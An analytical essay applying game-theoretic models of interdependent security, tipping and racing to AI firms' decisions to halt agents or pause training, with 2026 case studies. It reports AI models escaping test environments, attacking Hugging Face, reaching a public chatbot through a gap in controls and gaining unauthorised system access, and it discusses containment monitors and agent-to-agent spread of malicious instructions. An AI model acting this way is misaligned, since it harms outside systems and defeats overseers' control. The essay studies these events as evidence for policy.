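A precaution often protects a firm from its own mistakes but not from those of others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this situation with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started on another airline's flight from Malta.

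Agents that read one another's messages create a similar exposure. A firm that switches off its agent prevents attackers from getting in through it. But a hijacked agent at a business partner can still send the firm a convincing false invoice, which the firm's staff may pay.

In the model, p is the chance that an unprotected party suffers damage that starts with itself, q is the chance that damage spreads to it from an unprotected partner, L is the loss and c is the cost of protection. A party can suffer the loss only once. With p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95, the expected costs are:

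| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A: 95, B: 95 | A: 295, B: 100 |
| **A does not protect** | A: 100, B: 295 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B protects, A will spend 95 to avoid an expected loss of 100. If B doesn't, A's protection reduces its expected loss from 280 to 200, and A won't spend 95 to save 80. The difference of 20 between the two savings is pqL, the expected loss from cases in which damage would have come from both sources. A's precaution doesn't help in those cases, because B's failure would have caused the loss anyway.

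So protection is worth pL to a party whose partner protects, and pL(1 − q) to one whose partner doesn't. When

pL(1 − q) < c < pL,

"Both protect" and "neither protects" are equilibria, although the second costs each party almost three times as much in this example. The 2002 paper prints this inequality the wrong way round in one place, where no cost could satisfy it, and correctly later. If the cost is above pL, neither party will protect, and the problem can become an ordinary free-rider problem like the one in the two-firm example.

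The range of protection costs that allows two equilibria depends on how damage spreads. A bomb destroys only one plane, and with ten airlines, a bag transferred from one of them could go to any of the other nine. The expected harm to a protected airline from nine unprotected ones is (1 − [1 − q/9]^9)L, or about 183, and the two equilibria exist for costs between about 82 and 100. (The paper gives this harm as 18.4, which is too low by a factor of ten, but its threshold of 81.6 is nearly right.) A computer virus can keep spreading after it infects one machine. With ten computers, the harm from the other nine rises to about 866, and the range widens to between about 13 and 100. As the network grows, the lower end falls towards zero, so a computer owner would pay almost nothing for protection while all the others remained unprotected. A malicious instruction that agents copy and forward spreads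 in the same way as the virus.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies related mathematics to groups of agents built on one model. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They find that when damage can spread between agents, parties deciding separately spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows the further damage can spread. They distinguish this contagion from the "common shock" of a flaw in the shared model. Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits contagion but not the common shock, because every group still has the flaw. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the mathematical model to real deployments for later.

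### Tipping and the smallest group that achieves it

When there are two equilibria, a change by a few parties can make it worthwhile for all the others to follow, which economists call tipping. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a later paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, give an example with three airlines. Airline 3 passes on far more risk than the other two. When it doesn't screen its bags, screening is worth 63 to each of the others and costs them 85, so they don't screen either. If airline 3 starts, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of them, and both follow.

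Airline 3 won't start screening unprompted, because screening costs it 200 and is worth only 162 to it while the others don't screen. But if all the airlines screen, each smaller airline's expected cost falls from 433 to 85, so the smaller airlines could easily pay airline 3 the missing 38. Even without a payment, airline 3's own cost would fall from 352 to 200.

A "minimum critical coalition" is the smallest group whose switch to screening would lead everyone else to screen, which in this example is airline 3 alone. Heal and Kunreuther state that the cheapest group to persuade is always a minimum critical coalition, but their proof shows only that every member of the cheapest group is needed to tip the rest. If screening cost 75 for each of airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3, airline 3 could still tip the others by itself, and would need to be paid 37 to screen. Airlines 1 and 2 could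 together tip airline 3, and would need only 24 between them. A regulator or trade body should therefore compare the cost of persuading different groups before approaching the largest firm.

According to *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), a party's leverage over the others depends on how much danger it passes on and how close they already are to protecting themselves. Among AI deployers, a firm whose agents write to a large part of the market, such as an email or payments provider, would have leverage because of the danger it could pass on. Tipping can also proceed one party at a time. If airline 2's cost were 95 instead of 85, airline 3's change would at first bring in only airline 1, whose change would then bring in airline 2.

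Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could add pressure by requiring its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't screen theirs. Deployers could similarly block messages from agents with a known flaw, which would make those agents less profitable to run.

In the 2004 model, tipping requires losses that don't simply add up, so that a second disaster does little further damage. The ten-deployer example adds losses up, so the gain from running stays the same however many others halt, and no coalition can tip it. Allowing only one loss per firm would hardly change this. Nine other agents, each with a 1% chance of an accident, would ruin a given firm about 9% of the time. If they all halted, the value of the firm's own halt would rise from about $0.46m to $0.5m, still far below $2m. When others pose little danger, tipping can happen only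 within a small range of costs.

The weakest-link version has two equilibria, but its smallest critical coalition has nine members, because the tenth firm gains nothing by halting until all the others have. A first firm that halts publicly can still lead the others to halt if they reason ahead, but the benefit of any single halt isn't enough to make them follow.

### When caution by others encourages caution and when it replaces it

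In these models, a firm's precaution is sometimes worth more when other firms also take precautions. Persuading a few leading firms can then be enough to bring the rest along, an effect called tipping. In other cases precautions substitute for one another, so each firm that acts gives the rest a reason to relax. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping is impossible in these cases.

In their account, whether a precaution is reinforcing or substituting depends largely on how completely it protects whoever takes it. Screening is reinforcing because a careful airline remains exposed to careless ones. A perfect vaccine is substituting because vaccinated people are safe whatever others do, and those who skip it face less danger as more people take it. Research is also substituting when rivals can learn from the results for free.

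For the same AI hazard, other firms' halts can either weaken or strengthen a firm's reason to halt. Suppose a malicious instruction spreads between agents. If a firm is exposed only through its own agent, switching that agent off protects it completely, like a perfect vaccine. As more firms switch off their agents, the instruction spreads less, and the remaining firms have less reason to stop. If the firm can also be harmed through its partners, its own halt protects it only in part, and its partners' halts make its own more worthwhile.

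Halts reinforce one another when misuse needs only one running model, provided that customers don't flock to the last firm running. They also reinforce one another in a race where rivals share the risk of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two companies in such a race would restrain each other. Halts substitute for one another when they produce public warnings or investigations whose results everyone can use. When accident risks simply add up, halts do neither until customers start to switch firms and each halt makes the next less attractive.

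Attackers who choose their targets add another reinforcing effect. A visible burglar alarm sends thieves to the neighbours, who then have more reason to buy one. Criminals looking for agents to hijack would concentrate on those still running, which would increase the pressure on the remaining firms to halt. But some of the harm that a halt appears to prevent has only moved to somebody else. Grossklags and colleagues analyse attackers who always strike the least protected party and always succeed. No fixed level of protection is stable in that case, because each party wants to be only slightly safer than the least protected.

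Little research establishes which of these patterns real AI hazards follow. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work connecting AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on the point that individually safe systems may be unsafe together, fewer than on any other theme in the review.

The type of problem a single flaw poses can also change over time. While the ten firms' flaw is still secret, they need one volunteer to reveal it. Once it is public, each running agent adds its own share of the risk, and no firm can remove the share added by other firms' agents. If nearly all the users of halted agents then switch to those still running, the situation becomes close to a weakest-link problem.

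## Free-riding compared with honest disagreement about the danger

A dangerous system can stay on even when nobody is free-riding. Suppose one firm in the ten-deployer example studies the flaw and estimates the monthly chance of an accident at 0.1% instead of 1%. It then expects its agent to do $1.5m of harm a month (0.1% of $1,500m), less than the $2m the agent earns, so it would keep the agent running even if it cared about strangers' losses as much as its own. The firm's estimate may be badly wrong, but the firm isn't taking advantage of anyone's caution.

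Better evidence would change this firm's decision, because it would halt once it estimated the chance at more than 0.13%. A firm that counts only its own losses keeps running at any chance below 4%, so learning that the true figure is 1% would not change its decision.

### The most optimistic deployer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several parties who can each take a step that affects everyone, and who each act on their own estimate of whether it would do good. A harmful step goes ahead if even one party overestimates its value enough. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much because, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, all the other bidders thought the item was worth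 less.

In the model, each of N parties sees the true value of the step plus a random error of its own. If p is the chance that one party mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, p is about 16%. Four parties are then enough to raise the chance of a mistake to about one half. Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody is biased, since the errors are as often too low as too high. The average of many such estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which rises further above the truth as the group grows.

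The harmful step for a deployer is to keep its system running. Suppose the flaw is real, each deployer has a 90% chance of recognising the danger, and every deployer that recognises it halts immediately, whatever it loses.

| Number of deployers | Chance that all halt | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 20 | 12% | 2 |

If a single running copy is enough to cause a disaster, ten competent and well-meaning firms leave the public exposed 65% of the time. If the risk instead grows with the number of copies running, the one firm that missed the danger does limited harm unless the other firms' users switch to it.

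### How independent the judgements are

These figures hold only if each firm's mistakes are independent of the others', which is doubtful when firms use the same model and read the same documentation. If all ten relied on a single evaluation with a 90% chance of catching the flaw, all would halt 90% of the time and all would keep running 10% of the time, however many firms there were. The average number still running would be one, as before. A shared evaluation therefore helps a great deal with weakest-link hazards but does little for the average risk when each running agent adds to the risk.

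Combining separate judgements works better than either arrangement. If ten firms each reach their own view and then vote, a majority recognises the danger more than 99.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues propose majority voting as one remedy, along with sharing evidence and deferring to existing laws or customs. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. That moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

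A firm can also correct for the curse without talking to the others, by asking what it would mean if they had all decided differently. In one case worked out by Bostrom and colleagues, each of two parties should act only if the step looks better than neutral by at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error in its estimate. With four parties, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

Visible halts make this correction easier. Suppose each firm has a 90% chance of halting if the flaw is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is harmless. Each independent halt then multiplies the odds of danger by nine, so two halts outweigh a firm's own reassuring assessment, and nine make danger almost certain. But if all nine firms relied on the same report, their halts count as one piece of evidence, which the firm's own assessment cancels. A rival's decision to keep running is much weaker evidence of safety,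 because the motive may be profit.

### Private evidence and convenient conclusions

Firms may disagree about the danger because they have different evidence. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI published the details on 6 September. For that month, a deployer worried about similar models would have had to decide whether to halt them without knowing those details.

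Much of this evidence is also hard for outsiders to gather. 腾讯科技's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* describes how Anthropic searched more than 100,000 logs after Claude entered real organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests, then widened the search to nearly 500 million run records. Only a company that holds the records can run such a search. A company can also change its mind because of its own incidents. Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed, but *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that it later paused some training.

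A deployer that profits from running also has a motive to read weak evidence favourably. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes experiments in which people share a resource of unknown size. The less certain they are of its size, the more they overestimate it and the more they take. Researchers attribute this partly to optimism and self-interest, although some of the effect may come from how people judge averages when the possible values vary widely. Profit from an agent may similarly lead a deployer to believe sincerely that the agent is safe.

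Sharing all the evidence wouldn't end every disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. In the paper's model of rival states, a state's best choice switches to pausing once the risk passes a threshold. Two states with identical interests could therefore choose differently if their risk estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. People also disagree about what the danger is. While OpenAI was slowing its model development in August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026).

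A shared evaluation helps only if the firms trust the evaluator. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Anthropic has suggested METR, a group that tests AI models, but that sceptics think competitors would not accept METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Uncertainty can also cause free-riding among people who agree about the evidence. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to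 be any value in a range around 150. Members announced non-binding pledges before contributing.

| Threshold in chips | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
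| 100 to 200 | One group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

The theory predicts this sudden collapse. Within the uncertain range, each expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95 (€1 minus the €0.05 it pays back) and reduces the probability of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range in chips. Since disaster costs each player €15, the chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95). If the range is wider, each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

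The same thing can happen with ten deployers. Suppose there is a 10% monthly chance of an accident costing each firm $50m, unless enough firms halt to stop a malicious instruction from spreading. If everyone knows that seven halts are enough and six firms have halted, the seventh gives up $2m by halting and saves an expected $5m. But if the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each halt has a 10% chance of being decisive. Halting then saves a firm an expected $0.5m, as in the earlier ten-deployer example, and nobody halts. With these figures, cooperation survives if the number needed has two equally likely values, but not if it has three.

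Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups raised that much, compared with 30% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. The share was 40% when a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $84–$156, and 70% when the warning narrowed it to $108–$132. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half.

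Groups don't always reach a threshold even when they know what it is. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a further experiment with 750 people. When the threshold required half of a group's money, every group reached it if it was known, and 80% did if it was uncertain. When it required three quarters of the money, 64% of groups reached a known threshold and 28% reached an uncertain one.

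These results apply only partly to AI. The players knew that a threshold existed, the range it could fall in and how much they would lose, whereas deployers may know none of this. For hazards without a threshold, where each running system adds to the risk, uncertainty doesn't weaken the incentive in this way, because a firm can act on its average estimate. The games also left out customers who switch to rivals and harm to outsiders, which would both make cooperation between deployers less effective or harder to sustain. Still, the experiments give reason to expect that precise warnings, such as how many agents an attack needs to spread, will work better than general alarm.

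### Tests that tell the causes apart

Outsiders can't observe what a deployer believes, but they can ask what would make it halt. The table gives the answers to expect from a firm in each of four positions.

| Why the firm keeps running | Would it halt if all the others had? | Would it join a binding agreement to halt? | Would it halt if its losses were repaid? | Would the others' evidence change its mind? |
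|---|---|---|---|---|
| It free-rides | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It fears halting for nothing while others run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It ignores harm to outsiders | No | No | Yes | No |
| It honestly doubts the danger | Only if their halts persuade it | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the evidence is strong |

In the ten-deployer example, a free-rider would sign a binding agreement to halt but would keep its agent running without one. A firm that puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% would refuse to sign, because by its own estimate it makes $1.5m a month with all ten agents running. But a firm that accepts a chance of 0.3% and ignores harm to outsiders would also refuse, so refusing doesn't prove that a firm honestly doubts the danger.

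A company's willingness to join a coordinated pause doesn't prove good faith either. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. That suggests he worries about pausing alone, but Olson notes critics' objection that a joint slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage.

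An offer of repayment is most informative when a firm refuses it. A profit-seeking firm that thinks the flaw is harmless will take money to stop, just as a free-rider will, though in the example it would ask for $1.95m a month and the free-rider would ask for $1.5m. A firm that refuses full repayment probably doubts the danger or fears that its customers won't come back.

A regulator or trade body could help separate honest doubt from wishful thinking by asking each deployer to name in advance the test result that would make it halt. A firm that finds a new objection to every result isn't weighing the evidence. A firm that bans the agent from its own computers while selling it to customers evidently believes in the danger. High profits alone are weak evidence of insincerity, because firms that sincerely think the risk is low are also likely to build the largest businesses.

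Each cause has its own remedy. Free-riders need a binding agreement, or payments or liability that change what they gain by running their systems. Firms afraid of halting alone need credible public commitments from the others. If the firms ignore harm to outsiders, an agreement among themselves won't help, but liability or an order to halt can. Honest doubters need shared incident data and an evaluation they trust. Talking is unlikely to be enough for free-riders. In the experiment described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind, but it did not change what genuine free-riders did.

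### False alarms and vetoes

Deployers can also halt because of a danger that isn't real. If the flaw is harmless and each of ten firms has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise, there is a 65% chance that at least one will halt needlessly. If only one does, it loses its revenue, but users still have nine other agents. If all ten rely on one evaluation, the chance of a false alarm falls to 10%, but all ten agents stop when it happens. They would also all stop if ordered to halt on the same mistaken evidence.

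Caution does more harm when any one party can block an action. Suppose a useful repair to the shared model needs approval from all ten firms. With the same 10% error rate, at least one firm will wrongly object 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic party deciding, and give UN Security Council vetoes as a possible example.

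Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support their case for deferring to the group, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to them, builds on their concession. The historical argument supports deployers less than it supports dissidents, because a firm that keeps a profitable product on sale isn't usually acting against its own interests.

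How cautious to be depends on how much harm would come from wrongly continuing and from wrongly halting. For a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that wrongly continuing could mean human extinction, while wrongly halting could mean losing economic, medical and military benefits and falling behind countries that don't comply. The stakes are smaller in the ten-deployer example, where a halt costs $2m a month and saves $15m if the flaw is real. A firm that counted everyone's losses equally should therefore halt if it thought the chance of a real flaw was above 13%. If users would also lose $5m a month without the agent, the threshold would rise to 47%.

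## Mutual restraint among a few rival AI companies

When only a few companies lead a field, each can watch the others and respond to what they do. A company that slows down may give its rivals a reason to slow down too, whereas each of the ten deployers had to decide without knowing what the other nine would do. Economists have recently modelled this kind of restraint, and in 2026 the leading AI companies tried some of it. Both the research and the companies' attempts mainly concern training new models, so they are only indirectly relevant to halting products in use.

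### A race in which disaster ruins both firms

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh consider two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to top speed. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than their top speed, whatever the firms do. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and the risk may grow with the distance between them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

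Before any disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises. Firms that "race" advance at top speed, and firms that "pace" advance no faster than safety does.

In the ten-deployer example, every running system adds to the risk, but here the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. If the leader stops, both firms are safer until the follower catches up, whereas the risk stays the same if only the follower stops.

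Suppose a year of top-speed progress adds about 20% to a firm's own profit and takes about 10% off its rival's, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with 5% if both pace. Racing is worth an extra 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms would be better off pacing if the yearly risk of disaster were higher than 5%. A leader that drops to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points of growth, because it loses half of its own 20% and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will therefore slow down for its own sake only if the risk is above 10%. For firms that start level with each other and with safety, the outcomes are:

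| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 10% | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Both pace, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

More generally, if a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of top speed, the two thresholds are

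(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

When the risk grows with the distance from safety, the comparison uses the constant risk that would make racing equally unattractive.

The middle range resembles the weakest-link problem, because both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, a firm with a small lead slows down, and its rival races past the point where the two are level. The first firm ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. The loss is small partly because the risk in this example is close to the upper threshold.

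### Why a firm may pause alone

Above the upper threshold, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will, because a period without risk is worth more to it than the part of its lead it loses. The follower keeps racing while the leader's restraint protects it, which is free-riding in the ordinary sense.

A firm that stops can also count on its rival's fear of disaster. Once the rival is ahead, its choices determine the risk for both firms, and a disaster would end its own profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to bound the risk two firms could run in any equilibrium. The result requires safety to advance at more than half of top speed and the firms to discount future profits heavily enough.

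Restraint is harder to begin late. If the leader is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which the danger continues, so the leader may prefer to keep racing to hold its lead. Patient firms and faster safety research both make pacing easier to sustain. But when risk rises steadily with the gap between the firms and safety research, a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

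The thresholds also rise with the growth firms would give up. If progress raised profits ten times as fast as in the example, both thresholds would be ten times as high, and the firms would race despite risks that most people would find appalling. This makes it hard to rely on self-interest to restrain AI companies, whose products have improved and sold very quickly.

### Hidden progress

A company usually has a model for some time before releasing it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes a model that Anthropic planned to use only internally and considered somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed this model, but a company could hide one for a while.

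Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a rival sees new capabilities only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the pace can then race unnoticed for the whole delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, since neither can go faster than top speed. The threat of a future race still discourages cheating, but less as the delay grows.

With the figures above and future profits discounted at 15% a year, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about one year if the risk is 5.5% and almost five years if it is 7%. Below 5%, the firms wouldn't pace even with no delay. Above 10%, they would pace however long the delay. Secrecy therefore matters most when the case for restraint is only just strong enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving an outside evaluator such as METR access to a company's internal research, which would shorten the delay.

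### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is harm to outsiders. The two firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and at a 4% yearly risk they race no matter how many other people it would hurt. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took social losses into account. The companies may therefore choose much less restraint than the public would want, as the ten deployers did.

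The assumed disaster is also far worse for the companies than anything that has happened to them so far. If a company loses a few customers and faces a lawsuit after an accident, while its rival loses almost nothing, the two lack the strong shared interest that makes pacing possible in the model.

Other omissions could shift the model's results in either direction. A third company may ignore the understanding between the first two. Training costs nothing in the model, but real companies could save a great deal of money by slowing down together. Safety in the model also advances at the same rate whether or not anyone pauses, but the companies that paused in 2026 used the time for safety work.

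In the model, AI capability never falls. A firm can therefore stop improving its AI but can't switch it off, and AI whose capability is already ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause.

### Race experiments with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a two-company race online. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, far more than either could earn from the rounds.

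Only players who won or tied risked losing everything because of unsafe choices. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds played unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The planned tests found no effects. People chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general taste for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The findings about rivalry are less secure because they come from analyses the researchers decided on afterwards.

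The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Being behind had a weaker effect. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen the unsafe option themselves, the estimates suggest that a lead instead made another unsafe choice more likely. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates its evidence.

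The experiment also can't show whether people free-ride on others' caution, because an unsafe choice never endangered the opponent. It does show that people may copy a rival's risk-taking even when doing so endangers only themselves.

### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the two-player game to seven language models and collected 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

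The effect of being behind varied by model and by instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose that option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time in any position.

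It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results might matter for a company that let AI agents make its competitive decisions, but they provide little evidence about how executives behave.

### The pauses of August 2026

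In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons for slowing down.

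Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research systems from running advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards, as did many tasks involving Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

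OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4m and $15m. Neither figure includes lost sales, because OpenAI kept selling its products.

Anthropic took a different public position on 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement. It said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed the company's own pause. It was a response to three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during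 security tests, and to a fourth reported by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Its released models stayed in use throughout. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of the pause, but described other sacrifices, most made before the incidents. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and stopped developing most new product features for a time. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month.

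Anthropic said that no pause was necessary before it disclosed its own, but the dates suggest that its pause was already under way on 14 August. The statement and the pause are compatible, since suspending some training environments is a much smaller step than pausing a company's most capable models. Still, for some weeks OpenAI and the public probably didn't know that Anthropic had stopped anything. A pause that rivals don't know about does nothing to encourage them to slow down.

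### The September call and the later pauses

Pressure for joint action had been building since July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, but the call did not commit anyone to stop anything. According to Condon, President Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

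OpenAI paused again on 25 September. Condon linked the decision to the incidents on US government websites, which the company had disclosed hours earlier. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces it to a separate escape on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the controls on its internet access. 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026) adds that the model used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff began to review it three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the training run. The procedure OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss such an alarm within 30 minutes.

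This pause was broader than the first. It covered training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's newest models, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It kept selling its products during the pause. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, reports that four days into the pause OpenAI released a new model, which it classed as critical for hacking. These reports give no estimate of what the pause cost OpenAI, and there is no public sign that a rival stopped training in response.

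Anthropic's next step was not prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei measured the sacrifice in time rather than money, and called six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

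The benefit to everyone else may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, every seventeen days of delay by Anthropic would postpone those capabilities by about one day.

### What training pauses can show about halts

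These episodes show that leading companies will sometimes delay valuable work without a legal order, but not that they would switch off a product that earns money, because none of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic lost time and computing during their pauses, but their customers could keep using their products. The year's best-known withdrawal, of Anthropic's Fable 5, followed a government order.

Parts of OpenAI's pauses count as halts, since the company stopped running agents it was using in its own research. But no outside customer relied on those agents, so no rival could take over their users. These halts therefore provide little evidence about a halt that would send paying customers elsewhere.

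Most of the pauses also protected the company that paused, because an agent that escapes from a company's test environment can damage its systems, reputation and legal position. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described them as competing to appear attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint not driven by self-interest, because no incident forced it, although a company has its own reasons to protect a model's weights from theft.

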